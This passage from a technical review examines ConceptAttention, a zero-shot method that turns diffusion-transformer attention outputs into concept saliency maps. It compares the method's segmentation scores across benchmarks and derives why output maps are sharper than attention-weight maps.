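Both results can be true, since scores may rise over the full 19 blocks and still swing widely among the last nine, and the two teams used different photographs and tasks. But in that case "deeper is better" is poor advice for choosing a single block, because the next block may be much worse. Finding a good block requires photographs with hand-drawn masks, which a zero-shot method isn't supposed to need. Averaging over many blocks avoids the choice, which also explains why ConceptAttention can work well without anyone knowing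 what causes the swings.

### Reading a photograph

When FLUX.1 generates an image, the program can store the attention outputs at each denoising step. A photograph has no denoising steps, so the method mixes the compressed photograph with noise before running the model. A single pass is enough, during which the program saves $o_x$ and $o_c$ from each dual-stream block. The map does not use the velocity that the network predicts at the end. Chakraborty and colleagues timed one such pass at 0.86 seconds on an Nvidia A100 for an image of 4,096 patches.

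Helbling and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell for all their experiments, a distilled version of FLUX.1 trained to generate images in far fewer steps than the original. Baniecki and colleagues also used it, as did Chakraborty and colleagues, both with four steps. The three papers' results about blocks and timesteps therefore all concern the same network, and the slower versions of FLUX.1 could behave differently.

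The prompt is another choice, and Baniecki and colleagues leave it empty. They describe the original ConceptAttention protocol as using an artificial prompt that lists the concepts, such as "a dog, a tree". The image patches can attend to the class names in such a prompt, which changes the patch outputs as well as the concept vectors. With an empty prompt, the names enter only through the concept tokens, which don't affect the patch outputs.

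The noise is random, and a different draw gives a different mixture and a somewhat different map. Chakraborty and colleagues use a single random seed for all their results, so one can't tell from their scores how much of a small difference between two settings is due to chance.

### How much noise to add

Helbling and colleagues tested a range of timesteps and found that the middle ones gave the best maps, even though noise hides part of the picture. The good range extended towards less noise but not to zero. They used timestep 500, where the mixture is half noise, for their other experiments. They chose it by its segmentation score, so this setting, like the choice of blocks, relies on some photographs with known masks.

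A sweep by Chakraborty and colleagues on PASCAL VOC showed a similar pattern. They read FLUX.1-schnell at steps 1, 2 and 3 of a four-step run, which correspond to timesteps 750, 500 and 250 if the steps are evenly spaced and numbered from zero. The mIoU was 54.8 at step 1, 56.2 at step 2 and 53.4 at step 3. Their refinement was on throughout and may have reduced the differences by repairing the weaker maps. Averaging all three steps, which is one of their repairs, gave 57.4.

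There are at least three possible explanations for the peak. The simplest is that the network works best on the kind of input it was built for. Helbling and colleagues add noise because FLUX.1 was built for noisy images, and no step in a four-step run of FLUX.1-schnell starts from a clean one. *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan, 2026) gives the same reason for adding noise to photographs before passing them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model. In its test on Cityscapes, however, leaving out the noise lowered the mIoU only from 27.8 to 27.2. If FLUX.1 behaves similarly, unfamiliar input explains at most a small part of the peak.

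The training objective offers a second possible explanation for the higher scores at middle timesteps. FLUX.1 has to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the noise minus the image. At timestep 0 its input is $x_0$ itself and contains no trace of $\epsilon$, whose average is zero. The best prediction is then $-x_0$, which the network can produce by reversing the sign of its input, without recognising what the image shows. Near timestep 1,000 there is almost nothing left to recognise. In between, the image is damaged but still legible, and recognising a blurred shape as a dog helps the network predict the missing detail. The most useful representations would therefore occur at the middle timesteps, though none of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

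The third explanation is that the network groups the image differently at different noise levels. Nakhli and colleagues compared attention maps for individual pixels with two sets of outlines for PASCAL VOC photographs, one for whole objects such as cars and one for parts such as doors and tyres. In every diffusion model they tested, the maps matched whole objects better at high timesteps, where there is more noise, and parts better at low timesteps. In one example, a point on a truck's tyre is most similar to the truck and the building behind it at high noise, but only to the wheels at low noise.

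This would explain why maps from nearly clean photographs score badly on benchmarks that test for whole objects. The map for "dog" might cover the head and miss the legs, which counts as an error even if the network has correctly separated the head from the legs.

Nakhli and colleagues use the pattern to choose a timestep for each pixel instead of one for the whole image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they compute how similar a pixel is to every other pixel, repeat this over a range of timesteps, and look for points where these similarities change abruptly. These changes divide the timesteps into levels, usually three to five per pixel, from small details up to whole scenes. The second level worked best on Cityscapes, with an mIoU of 27.8, compared with 25.6 when all pixels used the same fixed timestep. The first and third levels scored 25.5 and 25.3, and the fifth scored 12.4.

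Their method compares pixels with one another and uses no concept vectors, so the 2-point gain doesn't show that ConceptAttention would benefit similarly. The gain does suggest that the best timestep could depend on the word. If the levels in FLUX.1 resemble those in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a map for "wheel" should be sharpest at a lower timestep than a map for "truck". One could test this by mapping both words over a range of timesteps, using photographs with outlines for objects and parts.

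## How well the maps segment images without training

On photographs with one main object, ConceptAttention's maps match hand-drawn outlines better than maps from any other interpretability method in Helbling and colleagues' first comparison. On scenes with many classes, they do worse than maps from CLIP and Stable Diffusion 3 in a later comparison. This difference comes partly from the images and partly from how much information the method is given in advance.

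### What the test gives away

Helbling and colleagues took their single-object test from earlier work on explaining vision transformers. They give the method the correct class for each photograph, along with fixed background words such as "grass" and "sky". Values above the map's mean count as the object, and the rest count as background. Only the multi-class test assigns each patch to the word that scores highest there.

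In open-vocabulary segmentation, a model normally has to label every pixel using a list of words from the user, some of which may not apply to the picture. It must work out which classes are present as well as where they are. The single-object test involves only the second task. A method can't lose points for finding a dog in a photograph of a boat, because it isn't given the word "dog" for that photograph. Cutting the map at its mean also guarantees that the method finds something, since any map that isn't uniform has patches above its mean.

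ConceptAttention seems to segment images much better when it is given the class in advance. On VOC images with one class, it scored about 12 points lower when Baniecki and colleagues listed all 20 classes than when Helbling and colleagues supplied the correct one, although the two tests also differed in other ways, including the prompt.

The background words also help, but how much depends on the image. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *AnchorDiff*, a paper on a competing method, object that ConceptAttention needs background words that suit the scene to produce a clear map for a single concept. If a dog is in a field, the patches around it can be assigned to "grass" and "sky", but if it is on a kitchen floor, only the general word "background" is much use.

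The cut at the mean favours maps with a particular shape. Take ten patches, of which three show a dog, and two maps that both rank the dog's patches above all the others:

| | Dog patches | Seven other patches | Mean | Patches above the mean | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even map | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.10 each | 0.34 | 3 | 100% |
| Peaked map | 0.60, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.02 each | 0.09 | 1 | 56% |

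Both maps have an average precision of 100%, and a cut at 0.05 would give the peaked map a perfect mask as well. But its one very high value raises the mean above the values of the other two dog patches, so a cut at the mean leaves them out. This matters when comparing output maps with attention-weight maps, because their values may be distributed differently.

### One object per photograph

The first version of the ConceptAttention paper, from February 2025, compares the method with 11 others. All its figures for ConceptAttention come from FLUX.1-schnell. The table shows the main results in percent:

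| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation mAP | Single-class VOC mIoU | Single-class VOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1-schnell | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | 88.90 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.56 | 88.79 | 55.95 | 88.34 |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 61.95 | 86.03 | 57.08 | 86.74 |
| Attention weights | FLUX.1-schnell | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 |
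| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.50 | 81.61 | 56.24 | 84.79 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 78.01 | 45.01 | 83.04 |

TransInterp and TextSpan produce maps from CLIP's image encoder. TransInterp traces the match between an image and a text back through the network to individual patches, while TextSpan describes each patch in terms of text concepts. DINO is a vision transformer trained on images without captions or labels. Its map shows which patches the network attends to overall, so it's the same for every word.

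ConceptAttention scores highest on every measure in the table, but DINO, which can't take a word as input, comes within 1.6 points of it on ImageNet-Segmentation. Most photographs in this dataset show a single central object, so a method can do nearly as well by finding whatever stands out. A high score is therefore good evidence that a map separates an object from its background, but weak evidence that it responds to a specific word such as "dog".

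On VOC, ConceptAttention's lead over DINO grows to 12 points, as its score is 5 points higher than on ImageNet-Segmentation and DINO's is 5 points lower. One possible reason is that VOC photographs contain more clutter outside the 20 labelled classes. DINO may highlight a prominent object that has no VOC label, which would count as an error. Being given the name of the class would help a method ignore that object. One could test this explanation by giving ConceptAttention the wrong class for the same photographs and measuring how far the overlap drops. If the map for "boat" still covered the dog, ConceptAttention would mostly be highlighting prominent objects regardless of the word, much like DINO.

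The attention weights of FLUX.1 are the most direct comparison, since they come from the same network. ConceptAttention outperforms them on VOC by 22 points of mIoU but only 1 point of mAP. So the two kinds of map rank the patches about equally well, and most of the mIoU gap comes from using the mean as the threshold to turn the rankings into masks. On ImageNet-Segmentation the gap is 11 points of mIoU and 3 of mAP. Tuning the threshold separately for each method on a few photographs with known masks would make the comparison fairer, although it would no longer be strictly zero-shot.

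ConceptAttention's advantage still matters to someone who wants masks without tuning, because a simple rule can turn its maps into masks. But the mIoU figures overstate how much more information its maps contain about where the object is.

The choice of method can affect segmentation scores more than the choice of network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers, gave an mIoU of 32.89 with CLIP on ImageNet-Segmentation, about what random labels would score. Restricting the same technique to CLIP's last layer raised this to 57.94. A network may therefore contain the information needed for segmentation even if its map is poor, and a difference in scores between two methods may not reflect a difference between their networks.

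The human outlines are imperfect as well. Helbling and colleagues show an image of a dog where the human outline includes a region between the ears and the body that their map leaves out. They see this as a sign that the task is ambiguous and human annotation has limits. One example can't show how often this happens, but it's a reason not to give much weight to a lead of one or two points.

### Several classes in one photograph

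The test on VOC images that can contain several classes demands more of the words. The first version of the paper gives these results:

| Method | Model | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1-schnell | 86.99 | 51.39 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 73.84 | 38.10 |
| Attention weights | FLUX.1-schnell | 79.52 | 27.04 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 62.89 | 10.97 |

DINO produces only one map, so it can't be included in the comparison on images with several classes. On these images, ConceptAttention scores 13 points higher than TextSpan and 24 points higher than FLUX.1's attention weights, a larger lead over the weights than on images with one class.

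Each patch now takes the highest-scoring word, which means that scores for different words have to be on a common scale. Suppose a picture has one patch of dog and one of sofa:

| | Dog patch | Sofa patch |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "dog" | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Score for "sofa" | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The "dog" map scores the dog patch higher than the sofa patch, and the "sofa" map does the reverse, so both have an average precision of 100%. But the "sofa" score is higher than the "dog" score at both patches, so the mask labels both as sofa and the mIoU is 25%.

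From a later test on VOC, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that DAAM's maps are informative one at a time but not comparable across words. DAAM's mAP was 75.7 but its mIoU was only 5.9, while ConceptAttention had a lower mAP of 71.1 and an mIoU of 52.7. ConceptAttention's maps are comparable enough to decide which concept a patch belongs to, which is useful for showing several concepts in one picture.

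Part of the fall in mIoU from 76.45 on single-class images to 51.39 here probably comes from the scoring rather than from worse masks. The background's IoU makes up half the mean when there is one object class, but usually only 1/21 of it when there are 20. A method with an IoU of 90% for the background and 60% for every object class would have an mIoU of 75% with one object class and 61% with 20. Accuracy, which isn't affected by this, fell only from 87.85 to 86.99.

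Most of the images in the multi-class test may contain only one class. The test uses all 1,449 photographs in the VOC 2012 segmentation validation set, and Zhang and Zhang describe the single-class set as a selection from the validation images. If Helbling and colleagues selected their 930 single-class images the same way, 64% of the photographs in the multi-class test show only one class. The average score would then be a weaker measure of performance on images with several classes than the test's name suggests. Scores for the other 519 photographs would be more informative.

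### Newer baselines and other generators

The published version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, a machine learning conference. In its abstract, Helbling and colleagues claim that ConceptAttention outperforms 15 other zero-shot interpretability methods on ImageNet-Segmentation, compared with 11 in the first version. They also extend the method to video generation.

In May 2026, Zhang and Zhang tested a larger set of competing methods, using Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large instead of FLUX.1. Some methods scored higher than ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation, where ConceptAttention reached an mIoU of 72.04 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 68.75 with Stable Diffusion 3. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, reached 73.24 in a version with registers, which are extra tokens that keep the attention maps cleaner. So a method that takes no word as input can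 beat ConceptAttention on this dataset, depending on the generator. On single-class VOC, ConceptAttention scored higher with both generators than DINOv2 with registers, which reached 67.27.

The same table shows how much results for a single method can vary between papers. DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 scored 47.62 on ImageNet-Segmentation in Helbling and colleagues' first version and 72.09 in Zhang and Zhang's table. GradCAM, which uses gradients to find the regions that affect a network's output, rose from 40.82 to 52.02. DINO barely changed, from 69.44 to 69.14. On VOC, most of the CLIP figures agree to within 0.2 points, but DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 scored 18 points higher in Zhang and Zhang's table.

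Since the methods, models and datasets have the same names, the differences must come from details such as the prompt, the timesteps or the method of converting the map to a mask. A 24-point difference for one baseline is larger than ConceptAttention's lead over most of its competitors. If the first version's table had used Zhang and Zhang's figure for DAAM, DAAM would have ranked first on ImageNet-Segmentation, one point above ConceptAttention. ConceptAttention's large lead on single-class VOC would remain, because DAAM's higher figure there is only 63.29.

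Zhang and Zhang's results also allow a comparison of different maps from the same generator. One of their baselines is *Seg4Diff*, which makes attention-weight maps from selected layers.

| Generator and map | ImageNet-Segmentation mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation mAP | Single-class VOC mIoU | Single-class VOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3, attention weights | 67.92 | 86.79 | 68.77 | 92.16 |
| SD 3, *Seg4Diff* | 69.68 | 83.84 | 69.96 | 87.28 |
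| SD 3, ConceptAttention | 68.75 | 85.52 | 72.04 | 88.48 |
| SD 3.5, attention weights | 61.97 | 89.37 | 58.01 | 92.44 |
| SD 3.5, *Seg4Diff* | 66.01 | 83.29 | 67.88 | 87.36 |
| SD 3.5, ConceptAttention | 72.04 | 88.48 | 71.56 | 92.24 |

ConceptAttention's lead over raw attention weights depends on the generator. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the lead is 10 points of mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation and 14 on VOC, similar to the results with FLUX.1. With Stable Diffusion 3, it is only 1 and 3 points. Raw attention weights have higher mAP for both Stable Diffusion models on both datasets, which again suggests that output maps have higher mIoU mainly because they are easier to threshold.

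The pair 72.04 and 88.48 appears twice, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on ImageNet-Segmentation and for Stable Diffusion 3 on VOC. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the pairs is probably a copying error. The other two comparisons show the same ranking for mAP, though by small margins of 1.3 and 0.2 points. Zhang and Zhang were also testing their own method against all of these.

### Six benchmarks

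Chakraborty and colleagues ran the widest comparison in August 2026. Besides VOC, they used ADE20K, Cityscapes with its 19 classes, and three other datasets. Pascal-Context labels 59 classes, including surfaces such as grass and road as well as objects. COCO-Object covers only the object classes of COCO, while COCO-Stuff groups objects and surfaces into 27 broad classes. The table gives the mIoU in percent for methods without a refinement step:

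| Method | Model | VOC | Pascal-Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Object | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1-schnell | 52.7 | 44.6 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| *Seg4Diff* | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 46.7 | 48.4 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 43.4 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 23.5 | 30.8 | 27.0 |
| GradCAM | CLIP | 39.7 | 40.5 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 29.0 | 26.6 |
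| TransInterp | CLIP | 19.2 | 25.8 | 20.7 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 |
| OVAM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.8 | 18.2 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 5.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

OVAM is another method that reads the cross-attention weights of a U-Net.

On VOC, another team reproduced the ranking that Helbling and colleagues reported, with ConceptAttention ahead of TextSpan and TextSpan ahead of DAAM, though it chose its own settings and word lists. ConceptAttention scored 52.7 in that team's test and 51.39 in the first version of Helbling and colleagues' paper.

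Among the other datasets, ConceptAttention falls behind TextSpan and GradCAM on ADE20K and Cityscapes, and *Seg4Diff* beats it on those two and on Pascal-Context. On COCO-Object, the top three methods are within half a point. Averaged over all six datasets, ConceptAttention scores 33.4, TextSpan 33.2 and *Seg4Diff* 36.1. So output maps from FLUX.1 have no clear general advantage over a good map from CLIP, a much older and smaller model. Their advantage is largest on VOC, where Helbling and colleagues first demonstrated it.

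A method can be good at separating one known object from its surroundings and still be poor at choosing between classes. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a single-object test, TransInterp was the best CLIP method in the first version of the ConceptAttention paper, 21 points above GradCAM. Here GradCAM beats TransInterp on all six datasets, by 7 to 21 points.

ConceptAttention has higher pixel accuracy than *Seg4Diff* on the two datasets that outline objects and treat everything else as background. It labels 87.7% of pixels correctly on VOC, against 73.7% for *Seg4Diff*, and 77.4% on COCO-Object, against 60.4%. On the datasets that also label grass, walls and roads as separate classes, ConceptAttention is behind by 1 to 11 points on three and ahead by less than half a point on COCO-Stuff. It seems to be especially good at keeping object labels off the background, which matters much more on VOC than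 on datasets with no single background class.

### Why ADE20K and Cityscapes are harder

Every leading method scores lower on ADE20K than on VOC. ConceptAttention's mIoU falls the most, by 30.5 points, compared with 11.7 for *Seg4Diff* and 11.0 for TextSpan. Chakraborty and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and several things change at once.

The most obvious explanation is the length of the list, given Baniecki and colleagues' finding about irrelevant words. Each VOC image came with a short list, but every ADE20K image came with all 150 classes. Many ADE20K classes also have similar names or meanings, such as "chair", "armchair", "seat" and "swivel chair", and these compete for the same patches, just as "dog" and "puppy" did in the earlier example. A long list can also hurt the results through the attention among concepts, because all 150 tokens contribute to every concept vector. TextSpan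 has no equivalent step, which could explain why it does better.

Multi-word class names could add to the problem. ConceptAttention is designed for single-token concepts, but ADE20K includes "chest of drawers" and Cityscapes includes "traffic light" and "traffic sign". Shortening the last two to "light" and "sign" keeps them distinct but makes both more ambiguous. VOC's short class list also includes a few multi-word names, such as "potted plant".

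Image resolution is a weaker explanation. The coarse patches on Cityscapes photographs probably lower every method's score there, but Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use the same grid, so patch size can't account for *Seg4Diff*'s 7-point lead.

The mAP scores suggest that ConceptAttention's maps for individual words also rank the patches less well, so a better way of choosing between words would not be enough. On ADE20K, its mAP is 34.1, against 51.8 for TextSpan and 53.9 for *Seg4Diff*. Its mAP is lower than both on all six datasets, even on VOC, where its mIoU is the highest. A softmax over all the words could cause some of this gap, because a patch's share for "chair" falls when "armchair" also fits it. Computing the mAP from the dot products before the softmax would show how much.

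Running ConceptAttention on ADE20K with only the classes in each image, and on VOC with all 20, would separate the effect of the class list from that of the scenes. If the gap to TextSpan on ADE20K mostly disappeared, the method would still be useful to someone who asks about a few words at a time, as most people do with saliency maps. If the gap persisted, it would mean the maps themselves are worse in cluttered scenes.

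### Limits of the comparison

Each diffusion method in the six-benchmark table runs on the generator from its original paper, so *Seg4Diff*'s lead on ADE20K could come from its choice of layers or from Stable Diffusion 3. Zhang and Zhang's results with matched generators don't settle this because they involve photographs with one object. On those photographs, *Seg4Diff* and ConceptAttention were within about 2 points of each other on Stable Diffusion 3, and ConceptAttention was ahead on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Running both methods on one generator with ADE20K's full list of classes would give a clearer answer.

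Chakraborty and colleagues also had a reason to prefer low scores for unrefined maps, because they were testing their own refinement method and weak maps leave it more room for improvement. Their VOC score closely matches Helbling and colleagues', which is some reassurance. Their interpretation is less reliable, because they credit refinement with returning diffusion models to first place on ADE20K and Cityscapes, although their own table shows unrefined *Seg4Diff* ahead of every CLIP method on both.

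These comparisons also omit stronger CLIP methods. GradCAM, TransInterp and TextSpan, which they include, were all designed to explain a model's behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues describe another family of methods that adapt CLIP for segmentation without training, by changing how patches attend to one another in its final block or by borrowing spatial detail from DINO or from Segment Anything, Meta's segmentation model. Their results include none of these methods, so their claim to the best scores among training-free methods covers only the methods in the table.

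Helbling and colleagues similarly excluded Segment Anything from their comparison because it was trained on a large dataset of masks, and methods that group patches by similarity because those don't take text. The second reason is odd, since they included DINO, which doesn't take text either and was their closest competitor on ImageNet-Segmentation. But the narrow comparison suits their aim of learning what FLUX.1 already represents. Segmentation scores can't show whether the model uses that information to generate an image.

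Trained open-vocabulary segmenters are more accurate than any of these methods, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge. Some learn to match the vector at each pixel to a text vector, while others first propose regions and then use CLIP to name them. They need masks or captions for training, and neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Zhang and Zhang include them in their main comparisons. In Tang and colleagues' test, DAAM scored 19 points below the trained segmenter Mask2Former, which gives a rough idea of the difference in accuracy. That test used an older generator and a segmenter with a fixed set of classes, so the gap can't serve as an estimate for FLUX.1.

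## Why output maps are sharper than averaged attention weights

Helbling and colleagues compared maps made from attention weights, value vectors and attention outputs in FLUX.1-schnell. The attention outputs gave the best maps, and the value vectors did no better than chance. The paper does not derive a reason for this result.

### Three maps from one network

The table gives their results on ImageNet-Segmentation in percent. "Softmax" here means the softmax over the listed words at each patch, not the one inside the attention layer.

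| Map made from | mIoU, no softmax | mIoU, softmax | mAP, no softmax | mAP, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 49.91 | 59.90 | 73.17 | 87.23 |
| Value vectors | 29.81 | 29.68 | 65.79 | 39.61 |
| Attention outputs | 64.95 | 71.04 | 88.39 | 90.45 |

Every row uses the same network, photographs and scoring. The rows differ only in which vectors the method compares: a query with a key, a value with a value, or an output with an output.

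Maps from attention outputs score 15 points higher in mIoU than maps from attention weights without the softmax, and 11 points higher with it. The softmax helps the weights more, especially in mAP, where it adds 14 points to the weights and only 2 to the outputs. A likely reason is that some patches get high attention from every word, which causes much of the error in the raw weights. The softmax removes this shared error by comparing the words at each patch. Suppose a bright lamp scores 5 for both "dog" and "grass", while a patch of dog scores 3 for "dog" and 1 for "grass". The raw "dog" map ranks the lamp above the dog. After the softmax, the lamp gets 0.5 and the dog 0.88, because only the difference between the words' scores counts.

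### How outputs spread a concept's attention

The attention layer's equations suggest an explanation for the remaining gap. The derivation below is reconstructed from those equations and is not a published result.

Assume for now that patches and concept tokens attend only to image patches. Let $V$ be the table of the patches' value vectors, with one row per patch. Let $A_x$ hold the weights with which patches attend to one another, and $A_c$ the weights with which the concept attends to the patches. Then

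$$o_x = A_x V, \qquad o_c = A_c V$$

and the dot products that make up the output map are

$$o_x o_c^{T} = A_x\,(V V^{T})\,A_c^{T}$$

The rightmost factor, $A_c^{T}$, is the concept's attention-weight map. The middle factor, $VV^{T}$, contains the dot products between the values of every pair of patches, so multiplying by it spreads the concept's attention to all patches with similar values. Multiplying by $A_x$ then replaces each patch's score with an average over the patches it attends to. On this account, an output map is an attention-weight map that the network's image features have spread out and smoothed.

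In an example with three patches, patches 1 and 2 belong to a dog and have the value (1, 0), while patch 3 is background with the value (0, 1). The concept "dog" puts most of its attention on patch 1. Patches 1 and 2 each attend to patches 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, while patch 3 attends to them with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| | Patch 1 (dog) | Patch 2 (dog) | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
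| Concept's attention weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After spreading to similar values | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After averaging over attended patches | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The weight map doesn't separate the second dog patch from the background. Thresholding it at its mean, 0.33, keeps only patch 1, while thresholding the output map at its mean, 0.63, gives the correct mask.

Here the repair comes entirely from the similarity of values, and the averaging only reduces the contrast. Averaging helps when a patch has an atypical value. Suppose patch 2 shows the dog's collar and has the value (0.4, 0.6). After spreading, the scores are 0.84, 0.43 and 0.16, so patch 2 falls just below the mean of 0.48 and drops out of the mask. If it still attends to the patches as before, averaging changes the scores to 0.59, 0.59 and 0.26, which puts patch 2 back in the mask.

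Outputs also discount attention to patches that contribute little to the concept vector. Suppose "dog" puts 0.6 of its attention on a sky patch with the value (0.1, 0.1) and 0.4 on a dog patch with the value (2, 0). The weight map is brightest on the sky. The concept vector is the weighted sum of the two values, (0.86, 0.06). Its dot product is 0.09 with the sky patch's value and 1.72 with the dog patch's value, so the dog patch scores higher.

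Spreading should also help when words compete for patches. Suppose an image has three sofa patches with identical values and one dog patch. "Sofa" gives the sofa patches weights of 0.80, 0.02 and 0.02, and the dog patch 0.16. "Dog" gives each sofa patch 0.05 and the dog patch 0.85. If each patch takes the word with the larger weight, two of the three sofa patches are labeled "dog", since 0.05 is more than 0.02. After spreading, every sofa patch scores 0.84 for "sofa" and 0.15 for "dog", so all three are labeled "sofa". Each patch's score now depends on the total attention a word gives the object, however that attention is divided among the object's patches.

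"Sharper", the word Helbling and colleagues use in their abstract, is slightly odd because both steps are forms of averaging, which normally blurs a picture. These steps can still improve a mask when the object's values resemble one another and differ from those of its surroundings, because averaging then fills in the object more than it softens its edges.

### The terms left out

In the real layer, patches also attend to the prompt, and concept tokens attend to one another. With $V_x$, $V_p$ and $V_c$ for the values of patches, prompt tokens and concepts, and with $A_{xp}$, for example, for the weights of patches on prompt tokens, the outputs are

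$$o_x = A_{xx}V_x + A_{xp}V_p, \qquad o_c = A_{cx}V_x + A_{cc}V_c$$

Multiplying them gives four terms instead of one:

$$A_{xx}V_xV_x^{T}A_{cx}^{T} + A_{xp}V_pV_x^{T}A_{cx}^{T} + A_{xx}V_xV_c^{T}A_{cc}^{T} + A_{xp}V_pV_c^{T}A_{cc}^{T}$$

The term $A_{xx}V_xV_x^{T}A_{cx}^{T}$ is the one in the example. The term $A_{xp}V_pV_c^{T}A_{cc}^{T}$ contains no image values. It is large where a patch attends to a prompt word whose value resembles the concept's. So if the prompt contains "dog", the term amounts to a map of how strongly each patch attends to that word. An output map could therefore combine both directions of attention, from text to image and from image to text, which attention-weight methods usually use separately.

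Helbling and colleagues ablated the concept tokens' attention, which gives a rough idea of how much the terms contribute. The mIoU was close to chance when concept tokens attended only to concepts, which leaves just the two terms with $V_c$, and 61.96 when they attended only to the image, which leaves the two terms with $A_{cx}$. So image values in the concept vector seem to supply most of the information about location. The ablation doesn't fully separate the terms' effects, though, because changing what a concept token attends to in one block also changes its queries in the next.

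Each of the 24 heads has its own weights and values, and the output map sums the four terms over all heads. A head whose value vectors are twice as long counts four times as much in the dot product of outputs, whereas all heads count equally in an average of attention weights because each row of weights sums to one. Some of the outputs' advantage may come from this weighting of heads rather than from spreading between patches. Weighting each head's attention map by the squared length of its value vectors before averaging would test this.

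Position also affects attention weights and output maps differently. FLUX.1 rotates queries and keys according to a token's position, but not values, so two identical patches of fur can get different weights from "dog" because they are in different parts of the image. This can't fully explain why output maps are sharper, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds position codes to the patches at the start instead of using rotations, and its output maps still beat its attention weights by 10 points of mIoU on the same dataset.

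### Evidence for the account

The derivation would predict the value vectors' failure. A map made from values alone compares a patch's value, from the image matrix, with a concept's value, from the text matrix. The attention operation never compares values with one another, so training does not directly push the value of the word "dog" to point the same way as the value of a patch of dog. Once the concept token has attended to the image, its output consists largely of image values, so the comparison is between vectors of the same kind.

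Chakraborty and colleagues call the useful space "the output (value) space", which is misleading given these scores. Outputs are mixtures of values, and the mixing accounts for the difference between 71 and 30 points.

The account also requires patches of one object to have similar features. Zhang and Zhang measured this on 1,272 pictures that each contain two or three objects of similar appearance, such as a lion, a tiger and a leopard. They computed the cosine similarity between the attention outputs of pairs of patches, that is, the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. They did the same for the patches' rows of attention weights, which show how each patch divides its attention over the image. The table gives the averages in percent:

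| Pair of patches | Similarity of outputs | Similarity of attention rows |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | 79.40 | 21.83 |
| Two objects that look alike | 67.27 | 4.65 |
| Object and background | 41.80 | 1.13 |

Similarity between attention outputs links the patches of an object much more strongly than similarity between attention rows does, and filling in the object on a saliency map requires strong links. These similarities are between patches, while a saliency map compares patches with a concept. However, a concept vector made mostly from an object's values should behave much like one of the object's patches.

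The same figures also support the prediction that objects with similar values will score high together, since outputs are nearly as similar between two look-alike objects as within one. If patch 3 in the example showed a cat with the value (0.8, 0.6), the cat would score 0.82 after spreading and the dog 0.98, although the concept still put only 0.1 of its attention on the cat. Zhang and Zhang call the resulting errors concept leakage and also measured them directly.

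Their data also suggest that attention weights tend to be highest inside the right object but don't show its full extent, like the weights of 0.8 and 0.1 in the example. The single patch that a concept token attended to most was inside the correct object in 89% of 2,842 cases with Stable Diffusion 3 and 90% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, even though the pictures were chosen to be confusing. Yet whole maps made from the same weights separated the objects poorly.

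Zhang and Zhang found that attention between patches is mostly local. On a grid of 64 × 64 patches, the mean weight was 0.0218 between neighbours and 0.000086 between patches more than 16 positions apart. But there are so many distant patches that together they still receive between a quarter and a third of the attention. Averaging by $A_x$ should therefore repair small gaps like the collar, while joining the two ends of a long animal would depend more on the similarity of values.

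DiffSegmenter, a method for the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, averages without values. It multiplies a word's cross-attention map by the image's self-attention, which in the notation above gives $A_xA_c^{T}$, the output map without $VV^{T}$. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, it reached an mIoU of 33.4 and an mAP of 86.6, against 24.8 and 66.5 for OVAM, which reads the same generator's cross-attention without this step. Its mIoU was also 3 to 22 points higher on the other five datasets. DiffSegmenter also merges cross-attention maps of several resolutions, so self-attention may not explain the whole difference. Still, image self-attention seems able to improve a weight map considerably without any comparison of outputs.

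A study of Stable Diffusion 2.1 supports the more general point that attention weights leave out content. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) split each cross-attention head into a query-key circuit, which sets the weights, and an output-value circuit, which determines what a word adds to the image once a patch attends to it. They decomposed the output-value matrices into separate directions and set to zero the 15 to 20% most closely tied to nudity. The model then drew clothed figures or empty scenes. The edit didn't change the query and key matrices, which means that much of a concept's effect on the image depends on a part of the layer that attention weights don't show.

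It doesn't test the derivation, because cross-attention in a U-Net has no image values. A word receives nothing from the image there and has no attention output of its own. Helbling and colleagues therefore consider output maps unique to MM-DiTs. That may be too strong, because a U-Net's self-attention layers do have image values, and averaging those values, weighted by a word's cross-attention, would give something close to a concept vector.

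### Evidence against it

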